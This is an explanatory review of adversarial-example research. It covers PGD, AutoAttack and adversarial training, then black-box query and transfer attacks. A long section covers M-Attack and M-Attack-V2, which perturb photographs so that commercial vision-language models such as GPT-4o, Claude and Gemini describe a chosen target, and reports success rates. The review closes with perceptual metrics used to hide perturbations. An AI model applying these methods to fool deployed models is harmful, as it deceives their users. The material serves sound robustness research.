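A search of this kind can get stuck at a point that is the best nearby but not the best overall. Mądry and colleagues tested how much that matters by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at points far apart, but their final losses were very similar. They therefore conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies on the gradients of the loss.

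### Why a suite of attacks replaced PGD

The conjecture held up fairly well for networks trained as Mądry and colleagues proposed, but badly for many others. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame two features of ordinary PGD. The step size α is fixed, and a poor choice weakens the attack. The usual loss also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves a network's answers unchanged, but the slopes can then round to zero, as they did under defensive distillation. Researchers call this gradient masking. A defence may cause it by accident, and its designers then wrongly conclude that the network is robust because the attack failed.

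Croce and Hein's replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with settings that nobody has to tune:

- **APGD-CE** is PGD with the usual loss and an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress slows, and resumes from the best point so far.
- **APGD-DLR** uses a different loss, the gap between the top scores divided by a wider gap. In its basic form, scores of 10, 6 and 2 give (10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = 0.5, and so do scores of 10,000, 6,000 and 2,000.
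- **FAB** searches for the smallest successful perturbation.
- **Square Attack** makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein re-tested 49 models from recent papers and found lower robust accuracy than published for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases. For one CIFAR-10 network with a published robust accuracy of 31.4%, APGD-CE alone left 89.48% of images correctly classified, while APGD-DLR left none. On another network, Square Attack did better than all three gradient-based attacks. The robust accuracy of a network from Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%.

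A low accuracy under AutoAttack is more trustworthy than a high one, because an attack can prove that an adversarial example exists but not that none does. The designers of one MNIST network had proved that, for at least 93.32% of the test images, no perturbation within the budget could fool it. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so the attack missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of the images. Such proofs were not competitive for larger budgets on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum test for a new defence.

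### Accuracy at one, two and four brightness steps

Most papers report a single budget, usually 8/255. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) reports AutoAttack results at four budgets, along with a survey of whether people could see the changes. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of networks with ordinary training. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and CUB-200 contains photographs of 200 bird species.

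| Network | Data | Unaltered | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 91.67 | 39.15 | 6.46 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| WideResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 93.55 | 37.51 | 5.62 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 | 70.90 | 14.42 | 1.82 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| ResNet50 | CUB-200 | 73.72 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Changes of at most one brightness step make ResNet18 misclassify more than half of the CIFAR-10 images it had classified correctly. When the limit is four steps (4/255), it classifies about four images in 10,000 correctly. The larger WideResNet does no better. The bird photographs are 224 pixels a side and have 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so under the linear explanation they should be easier to attack. Part of the difference could also come from the task, since many bird species look alike.

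These are mostly white-box attacks, and all of them assume an attacker who can set every pixel exactly.

### Adversarial training

The main reply is to train on the attacks. Mądry and colleagues write adversarial training as one problem inside another:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

At each training step, the defender runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images with their correct labels. The attack has to be strong. Mądry and colleagues found that when large perturbations were allowed, networks trained on single-step examples learned to classify those examples correctly but had no resistance to PGD. The network also has to be large, because it must correctly classify a whole region around each image. Small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class.

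Their best CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for an ordinarily trained network. The non-robust features explanation predicts this lower accuracy on unaltered images, because adversarial training discourages a network from using these helpful but fragile patterns.

Redgrave and Czajka tried to recover some of this loss. Their method, SIP-AT, marks the pixels that matter most for recognising the object and leaves them unperturbed during training, so the network can still learn fragile patterns there. In the tests, the attacker may change any pixel.

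| CIFAR-10 network and training | Unaltered | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, PGD | 74.39 | 68.33 | 62.14 | 49.59 | 28.40 |
| ResNet18, SIP-AT | 82.34 | 77.69 | 72.40 | 60.15 | 35.10 |
| WideResNet-34, PGD | 83.85 | 80.07 | 75.96 | 66.31 | 45.52 |
| WideResNet-34, SIP-AT | 86.07 | 81.26 | 75.73 | 63.04 | 36.50 |

Both kinds of adversarial training help a great deal at small budgets. SIP-AT is not clearly the better one. It does better at every budget on ResNet18, but on WideResNet it falls behind from 2/255 onwards and is 9 points worse at 8/255. The ResNet18 baseline also looks weak. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) reported 50.45% under AutoAttack at 8/255 for a ResNet18 with a low-compute form of adversarial training, far above either ResNet18 figure in the table. On the bird photographs, PGD training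 cut ResNet50's ordinary accuracy from 73.72% to 34.63%, and its accuracy under attack at 8/255 was still only 4.59%.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured more broadly how much accuracy defended networks lose on unaltered images. It used 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defended networks with AutoAttack and ranks them by their lowest accuracy under any known attack. Where Bunzel could find an ordinarily trained network of exactly the same design, the defended one was less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, both at a perturbation budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, at the smaller budget of 4/255, the average loss was 8.5 points.

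### The best robust accuracy so far

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues set the CIFAR-10 record at 8/255 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), by training a very large WideResNet on 300 million synthetic images. RobustBench lists the network with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first. Bunzel gives a higher figure, 75.28% under AutoAttack, for MeanSparse, a modification of the same network that suppresses small variations in its internal features. RobustBench now lists MeanSparse at only 73.10%, because an attack adapted to the modification succeeded more often. On CIFAR-100, the best robust accuracy is 42.66%, with 75.22% accuracy on unaltered images.

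More computing power is unlikely to close the gap. A training step with a 10-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, and training the record network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated from a series of smaller networks that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. They treat this as a reason to look for better training methods and network designs. The estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates over nine orders of magnitude.

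People may not do much better than 90% either. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed participants images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the team's best network, and estimated that the original label no longer fitted about 10% of attacked images. One picture labelled "horse" no longer looked like a horse. Such images are not adversarial examples under the usual definition, which requires that people still see the original content, but the benchmark still counts the network's answers as errors.

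## Attacks on models the attacker cannot inspect: M-Attack

Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its parameters secret, so an attacker can't compute the slopes that PGD follows. The attacker can estimate them from the model's answers, or compute slopes on a surrogate model and rely on transfer. M-Attack, from 2025, uses transfer: it alters a photograph slightly so that commercial models describe it as a picture of something else.

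### Estimating the slopes from answers

Suppose an image has two pixels, and the score of the wrong class rises by 3 for each unit added to the first pixel and falls by 1 for each unit added to the second. The attacker doesn't know these slopes but can try changes and watch the score. Adding 1 to both pixels raises it by 2. Adding 1 to the first and subtracting 1 from the second raises it by 4. The attacker multiplies each trial change by the rise it produced and averages the results:

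½ × [2 × (1, 1) + 4 × (1, −1)] = (3, −1)

These are the true slopes. With a real photograph, the attacker tries random noise and stops long before the estimate is exact, because PGD can make progress with a rough direction.

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues used this method on an ImageNet classifier. They chose a wrong class at random for each image and allowed changes of up to 0.05, or about 13 brightness steps.

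| What the model returns | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

If the model returns only its top label, its output for the original image doesn't include the wrong class, so the attacker has no score to improve. The attack therefore starts from a picture of the wrong class and gradually moves it towards the original while keeping the wrong label on top. To replace the missing score, the attacker makes many copies of the current image, adds random noise to each, and measures the share that keep the wrong label. One image service then charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries, so 11,550 queries would have cost less than $30 and 2.7 million about $6,500. A version of the attack also worked on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned scores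 for only a few top labels.

Later attacks need fewer queries, usually hundreds to thousands, according to *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024). Some, such as Square Attack, don't estimate slopes.

The model's owner can interfere with these attacks by altering the scores. Adding random noise is a weak defence because an attacker can average it out with more queries. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, instead shift the probabilities slightly, without changing the top answer, so that the attacker's estimate points away from the true slopes. This made four query attacks less successful without reducing accuracy, but it can't stop attacks that don't use the scores.

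### Why transfer happens and when it fails

An attacker with a surrogate can prepare the whole perturbation without querying the target. Earlier explanations of transfer include similar weights, shared non-robust features and similar arrangements of features inside the networks. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020) reviews some others. Liu and colleagues proposed in 2016 that networks of different designs draw the boundaries between classes in similar places, so an image pushed across one network's boundary has a fair chance of crossing another's. Wu and colleagues found in 2018 that similar design and high test accuracy both make transfer more likely.

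*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) makes the idea more exact with two imaginary networks. Both give the same output for every image, but one's internal representation is a rotated copy of the other's. Any change to the image therefore affects both outputs equally. But a change made directly to one network's internal representation has a different effect when applied to the other's, because the same list of numbers points in another direction there. If the rotation is random and the representation has 512 dimensions, the effect on the second network is on average about 3.5% as large, and it is as likely to improve that network's output as to worsen it.

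They then trained ten ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights. Perturbations of the images worked almost as well on new networks as on the networks used to create them. Perturbations of internal layers mostly failed to transfer, though some at the first layer partly transferred, perhaps because the networks have not yet diverged much at that depth.

Real surrogates and targets do not compute the same function, so image perturbations made on one often fail on the other too. This mismatch matters most when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) notes that such a perturbation must have the same meaning across models, whereas an attacker who accepts any error only needs to disrupt the right answer. In *A Little Robustness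 Goes a Long Way* (2021), surrogates given a small amount of adversarial training produced perturbations that transferred better, even to networks of very different design. These perturbations depend less on a few fragile features that the target may not have.

### Matching the representation of another picture

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in text. Its image encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which the language model uses to answer the question. Commercial encoders are secret, but researchers can download others, such as the CLIP family, which were trained to match images with their captions.

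*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) used such encoders as surrogates. The attacker picks a target image showing what they want the model to report, then perturbs the source image until an encoder gives both images similar embeddings. The attacker can also match the source image to a written description, but matching it to a target image worked better.

M-Attack, which Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, uses several surrogates and compares parts of the images. At each step it looks for a δ that does the following:

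maximise the average over surrogates f of cos( f(crop of x + δ), f(crop of target) ), provided that ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here cos is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. The attack searches within the budget much as PGD does. The surrogates don't need to share a coordinate system, because each compares two pictures in its own feature space and the perturbation consists of pixel changes. This is consistent with the result from Gupta and colleagues.

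Averaging over surrogates favours changes that affect all of them similarly. Suppose one perturbation gives similarities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 on three encoders, and another gives 0.5 on each. The averages are 0.37 and 0.5, so the attack selects the second, which doesn't depend on one encoder's peculiarities. When Li and colleagues used a single surrogate instead, success fell by about 40%.

Cropping addresses a different weakness of older attacks, whose perturbations were spread almost evenly over the image and had little recognisable structure. Commercial models often detected something odd but could not identify it. When these attacks failed on Gemini 2.0, between 45% and 76% of its descriptions were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". M-Attack crops the altered image at random before each comparison and enlarges the crop to full size. A perturbation that only works when the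 encoder processes the whole image then scores badly, so the search has to put recognisable detail from the target into many overlapping regions.

Li and colleagues also tried matching whole images, which gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success on the commercial models. The perturbation had fitted the surrogates too closely, as a model can do with its training data.

### What counts as a success

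The researchers ask the commercial model to describe both the altered image and the target image. A language model then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and any rating above 0.3 counts as a success. This test is lenient, because a description that mentions both the original subject and the target's subject could pass.

A stricter measure uses keywords that people assigned to each target, such as "kid, eating, cake". At a budget of 16/255, M-Attack succeeded on GPT-4o for 95% of images by the similarity rating. GPT-4o's descriptions contained at least a quarter of the keywords for 82% of images, at least half for 54% and all of them for 13%. The loosest keyword threshold also counts coincidental matches. In later tests on GPT-6 Astra, the 2023 attack met this threshold about 13% of the time at every budget, although its success rate by similarity was only 1% or 2%.

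### The second version: steps that pull in different directions

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found that M-Attack was inefficient because its successive steps partly cancelled each other. The gradients from one step to the next had a cosine similarity of almost zero, meaning they were nearly unrelated, although two crops that share most of their pixels should produce similar changes to those pixels.

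One cause is that most of the surrogates are vision transformers, which cut an image into a fixed grid of square patches before processing it. Moving the crop by even a pixel or two puts different pixels into each patch, which changes the gradient everywhere. The other cause is that M-Attack also crops the target image. Each new crop gives a new embedding to aim for, and sometimes the crop leaves out the object that matters.

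M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients from ten crops of the altered image before each step. If g is the gradient from one crop, σ² its variance and ρ the average correlation between the crops' random parts, the variance of an average over K crops is at most

σ²/K + ρσ²(K − 1)/K

With K = 10, averaging removes nine tenths of the variance if there is no correlation, and about four fifths if the correlation is 0.1. For the target, M-Attack-V2 replaces drastic crops with mild changes and adds a few other pictures of similar content, so the target varies without changing much. It also carries over part of the direction from earlier steps. Together these changes raised the similarity between successive gradients to about 0.2. M-Attack-V2 did better after 100 steps than the original did after 500.

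Preparing each image still takes a lot of computation. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) suggests that attacks of this type need hundreds of steps partly because they usually start from random noise, which contains no information about either picture.

### Success rates by model and budget

The table gives success rates in per cent, judged by how similar the descriptions are. The M-Attack figures for the three oldest models come from Li and colleagues, and the other figures come from Zhao and colleagues. A dash means that they reported no result for that combination.

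| Model | M-Attack, 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | M-Attack-V2, 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 82 | 95 | – | – | 99 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11 | 46 | 78 | – | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 5 | 29 | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 23 | 40 | 13 | 44 | 68 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8 | 18 | 40 | 20 | 51 | 64 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6 | 12 | 24 | 19 | 49 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9 | 47 | 88 | 20 | 69 | 94 |
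| Grok 4.7 | 24 | 75 | 95 | 57 | 98 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | – | – | 85 | – | – | 97 |

Most of these tests used only 100 pairs of images, and the success rates are not very stable. For GPT-6 Luna at 16/255, Zhao and colleagues report 58% in one comparison and 76% in another. A test of M-Attack-V2 on 1,000 pairs gave 53% for Astra, 52% for Sol, 61% for Luna, 88% for Gemini and 97% for Grok. The order of the models is much the same as in the smaller tests, and the three GPT-6 models are clearly the hardest to fool.

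A budget of 16/255 is large, at twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10 and four times the usual limit for ImageNet. In a small user study, participants picked out 42% of the images that M-Attack-V2 had altered this much. At 4/255, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on the GPT-6 models at most 20% of the time, whereas a white-box attack at the same budget left an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with almost no correct answers. Producing a chosen description is harder than causing any error, but much of the difference probably comes from not having the target's gradients. Commercial models also seem harder to attack than open ones, which *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) attributes to their being less similar to the surrogates.

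The ranking of companies in the table can change with new models and with the attacker's choice of surrogates. In 2025 the Claude models resisted best and GPT-4o was easy to fool. By 2026 Claude Sonnet 5.5 was one of the easiest targets and the GPT-6 models were the hardest. M-Attack-V2's success rate on Claude 3.7 ranged from 5% to 70% depending on which two encoders the researchers used as surrogates, and the pair that worked best on Claude 3.7 worked worst on GPT-4o. Adding two encoders of other kinds to the usual set raised success on the GPT-6 models by 7 to 14 percentage points. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the attacker chose unsuitable surrogates.

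Reasoning before answering gives little protection. M-Attack succeeded on 94% of images with OpenAI's o1, and M-Attack-V2 on 98% with o3. In some cases o3 zoomed in on a suspicious area and called it uncertain, but still described the target. Li and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model and its non-reasoning counterpart have similar vision components, so the reasoning starts from an embedding that is already wrong.

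Some ways of processing an image before the model receives it can weaken the attack. JPEG compression hardly affected M-Attack-V2, which still succeeded 97% of the time on GPT-4o. Zhao and colleagues also tried purification, in which an image generator adds noise to the picture and then removes it. Mild purification lowered the success rate to 72% and strong purification lowered it to 7%, but strong purification comes close to generating a new image.

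### One perturbation for many images

All the attacks above compute a new perturbation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that a single pattern can change a classifier's answer for most images. Their method goes through a collection of photographs one at a time. Whenever the current pattern fails to change the label, the method uses DeepFool to find the smallest further change that does, adds it to the pattern, and projects the result back within the size limit. It repeats this until the pattern changes the label on enough of the photographs.

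Patterns computed from 10,000 photographs and limited to 10 brightness steps changed the labels of 78% to 94% of new images, depending on which of six ImageNet networks the researchers attacked. A pattern computed from only 500 photographs, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's answers. Patterns computed for one network also fooled others, at rates of 39% to 74%. Most altered images ended up with one of a few labels, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect that those labels cover large regions of the space of images. Further training on perturbed images gave limited protection, reducing the success rate of a newly computed pattern on one network from 93.7% to 76.2%.

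Those patterns succeeded if they produced any wrong label. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* that it is much harder to make one pattern produce a chosen description on commercial models. M-Attack's perturbations succeeded on GPT-4o for 91.2% of the images used to prepare them but only 3.4% of new ones. Lu and colleagues explain that a perturbation made for one image tends to fit that image's particular details. In one of their examples, a similar method called FOA-Attack had relied on shadows in the original photograph.

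Lu and colleagues instead optimise one pattern over 20 photographs, so a detail found in only one of them helps little. They also give more weight to the parts of each image that can be made to resemble the target. At 16/255, their patterns succeeded on 61.7% of new images with GPT-4o, 56.7% with Gemini 2.0 and 15.9% with Claude. On GPT-4o, patterns optimised on only two photographs succeeded on 95% of those photographs but 9% of new images. Using ten photographs raised the rate on new images to 42.3%.

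## Scoring the change: pixel norms, SSIM and LPIPS

An attacker could raise every pixel value in a photograph by 8, or randomly raise some values by 8 and lower the rest by 8. The first change makes the photograph look a little lighter, while the second makes it look grainy, especially in smooth areas such as sky. Both changes fit a budget of 8/255, so the budget alone does not determine how visible a perturbation will be. Metrics such as SSIM and LPIPS are meant to measure such differences in appearance.

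### Two changes with identical norms

Both changes have an L∞ norm of 8 and the same L2 norm. Engineers often report L2 error in another form, the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared changes to the pixel values. It is 64 for both perturbations, which gives a PSNR of 30.1 decibels. A higher PSNR means a closer match, and doubling every change lowers it by about 6 decibels. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 16/255 budget has a PSNR of about 24 decibels, and one that changes every value by 1/255 has a PSNR of about 48.

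Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, introduced the structural similarity index, or SSIM. They assumed that human vision is adapted to pick out structure, so their index compares small patches of the two images in brightness, contrast and pattern. In its usual form,

SSIM = (2mm′ + C₁) / (m² + m′² + C₁) × (2·cov + C₂) / (s² + s′² + C₂)

Here m and m′ are the mean pixel values of the original and altered patch, s and s′ are their standard deviations, and cov is the covariance between them. The constants C₁ and C₂ keep the fractions stable when the other terms are close to zero. For pixel values from 0 to 255, C₁ = (0.01 × 255)² ≈ 6.5 and C₂ = (0.03 × 255)² ≈ 58.5. Identical patches score 1. The score for a whole image is the average over its patches.

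Brightening every pixel in a patch by 8 raises its mean from 128 to 136. The first fraction is then (34,816 + 6.5) / (34,880 + 6.5) = 0.998. The second is exactly 1 because the differences between pixels stay the same, so the patch scores 0.998.

Random changes leave the mean at about 128, so the first fraction is 1. If the changes are uncorrelated with the patch, the covariance stays at s² and the variance rises from s² to s² + 64. The second fraction becomes (2s² + 58.5) / (2s² + 122.5), which depends on how varied the original patch was.

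| Patch | PSNR, either change | SSIM, brightened | SSIM, random ±8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (s = 0) | 30.1 | 0.998 | 0.48 |
| Mild texture (s = 10) | 30.1 | 0.998 | 0.80 |
| Strong texture (s = 50) | 30.1 | 0.998 | 0.99 |

Wang and colleagues distorted a photograph of boats in five ways, each with a mean squared error of about 210. A uniform brightness shift scored 0.99 on SSIM and a contrast stretch 0.92, but scattered black and white pixels scored 0.77, blurring 0.71 and heavy JPEG compression 0.69.

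A visible change can still get a high SSIM. Wang and colleagues note that viewers can easily see the difference between the contrast-stretched boats and the original, but they wanted the stretched image to score well because it keeps nearly all the information about the scene. They designed SSIM to measure image quality and checked it against people's ratings of 344 compressed images, without asking whether anyone could tell that an image had been altered.

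### Texture, brightness and fine detail

The right-hand column of the table reflects visual masking, the tendency of one pattern to hide another that is similar in position, scale or orientation. Grain that stands out against a clear sky can disappear in gravel. An attacker who has to keep a patch's SSIM at 0.95 can add uncorrelated noise with a typical size of 1.8 brightness steps if the patch is flat, 3.7 if its standard deviation is 10, and 16 if it is 50. An L∞ budget allows the same change everywhere, so it is too generous in the sky or too strict in the gravel.

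SSIM also accounts for the brightness of the patch. Raising the mean of a dark patch from 20 to 28 gives a score of 0.95, while the same increase from 128 gives 0.998. This roughly matches human vision, which responds more to relative than to absolute changes in brightness.

Visibility also depends on scale. People are most sensitive to contrast in patterns of medium fineness. A very fine checkerboard needs more contrast to be visible, and from far enough away it merges into plain grey. SSIM does not capture this within a single patch. A checkerboard of +8 and −8 gets the same score as a patch with one half lightened by 8 and the other half darkened by 8, if neither pattern is correlated with the original.

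A later version, multi-scale SSIM, repeatedly shrinks both images and combines the results, which partly imitates viewing from different distances. When the image shrinks by half, each new pixel is the average of a block of four, so the checkerboard vanishes. Random changes of ±8 fall to a typical size of 4, and the contrast and pattern score of a flat patch rises from 0.48 to 0.79, then to 0.94 when the image is halved again. The half-light, half-dark pattern barely changes.

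Older metrics model vision more directly, weighting each error by the eye's measured sensitivity to it and by how much the surrounding image masks it. Wang and colleagues doubted that this would work well for photographs, because the underlying experiments mostly used spots, bars and gratings at the threshold of visibility. Few experiments had tested whether the results held for complex scenes or larger changes.

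### Colour difference

PSNR and SSIM treat red, green and blue as three separate greyscale images. CIEDE2000, a formula from the International Commission on Illumination, measures the difference between two colours. It converts each colour to three coordinates: lightness, a position between green and red, and a position between blue and yellow. An earlier formula from 1976 took the straight-line distance between the two points, which overstates differences between vivid colours. CIEDE2000 adds separate weights for lightness, colourfulness and hue, along with corrections for greys and blues.

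The table applies the formula to ordinary screen colours, written as red, green and blue values.

| Original colour | Change | L∞ | L2 | CIEDE2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey (128, 128, 128) | All three values +8 | 8 | 13.9 | 2.9 |
| Grey (128, 128, 128) | Green +8 | 8 | 8 | 6.8 |
| Grey (128, 128, 128) | Blue +8 | 8 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Yellow (230, 210, 30) | Blue +8 | 8 | 8 | 0.4 |

Changing green alone gives grey a tint, so the colour difference is more than twice as large as when all three values rise, even though the L2 norm is smaller. On vivid yellow, the same change in blue almost disappears. A colour difference of 1 is meant to be just noticeable, but such thresholds are approximate. Later experiments found a threshold of 2.3 for the 1976 formula.

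Colour scientists developed these formulas from comparisons of plain colour samples, and some of the 1994 version's weights came from tests of car paint. When researchers apply CIEDE2000 to a photograph, they compare the images pixel by pixel and combine the results, so the score doesn't account for masking or for how fine a pattern is.

### LPIPS: distance inside a network

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, compared images by the responses they produce inside an image classifier. Their metric, learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), works as follows:

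1. Run both images through a network trained on ImageNet, such as AlexNet or VGG, and record its responses at five layers.
2. At each position in a layer, treat the responses of all the layer's filters as one list of numbers, and rescale the list to length 1.
3. Subtract the two images' lists, multiply each difference by a learned weight for that filter, square the results and add them up.
4. Average over all positions in the layer, then add the averages for the five layers.

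As a formula,

d(x, x₀) = Σ over layers of [ average over positions of ‖w ⊙ (ŷ − ŷ₀)‖² ]

where ŷ and ŷ₀ are the rescaled lists, w holds the weights, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Suppose a layer has two filters, which respond to the original with (3, 4) and to the altered image with (4, 3). Rescaling gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so each entry differs by 0.2. With both weights at 1, this position contributes 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the altered image had produced (6, 8), the rescaled lists would match and the contribution would be 0. A change that strengthens all of a layer's responses in proportion therefore costs nothing there.

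To set the weights, Zhang and colleagues showed people a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and two distorted versions, and asked which version was closer to the original. They collected about 484,000 judgements, including those used for testing. The distortions included blur, noise, compression, small shifts, colour changes and flaws from image-processing networks. The standard version of LPIPS keeps the network fixed and, with VGG, fits only 1,472 weights to people's choices. People agreed with one another only 74% of the time. The AlexNet version agrees with individual judgements about 70% of the time, compared with 63% for L2 and for SSIM.

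LPIPS was fitted to people's judgements of which of two visible distortions is worse, not whether they would notice a faint one. Those judgements covered small patches and no adversarial perturbations, so relying on a low LPIPS score for an attacked photograph means extrapolating beyond them.

Researchers disagree about why LPIPS works. Zhang and colleagues found that networks with better features for classification also tended to match human judgements better, and concluded that "a good feature is a good feature". *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites later evidence that better classifiers can make worse metrics. It also questions whether deep features are necessary and proposes a metric based on linear prediction instead.

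### DISTS: tolerance for texture

Two photographs of the same lawn can look nearly identical even when no blade of grass is in the same place. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all compare images position by position, so they rate these photographs as very different. *Image Quality Assessment* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which all three metrics rated a visibly compressed picture of grass above a clean picture of another part of the same grass, although people preferred the clean one.

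Ding and colleagues designed deep image structure and texture similarity (DISTS) to fix this. It uses a modified VGG network with the raw image as an extra layer, so two different images never have a distance of 0. Each filter's responses across the image form one of 1,475 feature maps. For each map, DISTS calculates two terms much like the two fractions in SSIM. The texture term compares the average response in the two images. The structure term uses the covariance to check whether strong responses occur in the same places. The distance is 1 minus a weighted sum of these terms.

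Suppose one map has an average response of 0.50 on one lawn and 0.51 on the other, and the two sets of responses are uncorrelated across positions. The texture term is (2 × 0.50 × 0.51) / (0.50² + 0.51²) = 0.9998, while the structure term is about 0. The distance stays small only if the texture term is weighted more heavily than the structure term for that map.

Ding and colleagues chose the weights using two datasets. The first was KADID-10k, which contains human quality ratings for 81 photographs, each distorted in 25 ways at five strengths. The second contained pairs of patches cut from the same texture, and the weights were chosen so that DISTS would score each pair as similar. This tolerance for differences within a texture is useful for judging image compression but less useful for detecting tampering. An attacker could rearrange foliage or pebbles with little effect on the DISTS score,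 though a person comparing the two versions closely might still notice. DISTS also averages over the whole image, so it does not produce a map of where the changes are.

### Attacks that use perceptual scores as limits

An attacker can replace the pixel norm with any of these scores that has usable gradients. Hameed and György (2021) did this with SSIM in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*. Their attack uses a loss like Carlini and Wagner's and requires the SSIM between the original and altered images to stay above a chosen value. SSIM is awkward to optimise directly, so they set a separate limit for each of its two fractions.

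On a network adversarially trained on MNIST digits with an L∞ budget of 0.3, PGD within that budget succeeded on only 7% of test images, while the SSIM attack succeeded on nearly all of them. The comparison favours the SSIM attack because it had no limit on the change to any single pixel and could turn black to white. The elastic net attack, which penalises a mixture of the L2 norm and the sum of the absolute changes, is a fairer comparison. It succeeded every time but sometimes destroyed the digit. For one handwritten 3, it produced an unrecognisable image with an L2 distance of 2.69, an L∞ distance of 1.0 and an SSIM of 0.39. A version of the SSIM attack that started from this image reached almost the same pixel distances, 2.67 and 0.99, but an SSIM of 0.58, and the 3 was easy to read.

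*Demiguise Attack* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used LPIPS as the penalty in the Carlini-Wagner attack and compared it with PSNR and SSIM versions. All three versions fooled the classifier every time. The PSNR version left obvious noise, and the SSIM version left noise along the edges of the picture. The LPIPS version made larger changes, which often looked like altered lighting or contrast. This fits the rescaling step in LPIPS, since a change in contrast can strengthen or weaken many responses together. The claim that these changes are imperceptible rests on the researchers' own inspection of the images.

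Laidlaw and colleagues used LPIPS to set a fixed limit on how much an attack may change an image. At each step, their version of PGD estimates how a small change to the pixels would alter the network's internal responses, and limits the change in those responses instead of the change in the pixels. They also trained classifiers on the resulting images, and these classifiers resisted some kinds of attack that were not used in training.

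Other attacks rely on one particular weakness of human vision:

- **Inconspicuous colours.** Zhengyu Zhao and colleagues used perceptual colour distance as the penalty in 2020. Such an attack can make large changes to the blue values of a yellow flower but must leave a grey wall nearly alone.
- **Fine detail.** Wavelet attacks separate an image into a coarse version and the details that the coarse version lacks, and make most of their changes to the details. Suppose two neighbouring pixels both have the value 100. Changing them to 108 and 92 keeps their average at 100, so the coarse version stays the same. Changing both to 108 would alter it.
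- **Small warps.** The stAdv attack, which Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2018, moves pixels instead of recolouring them.

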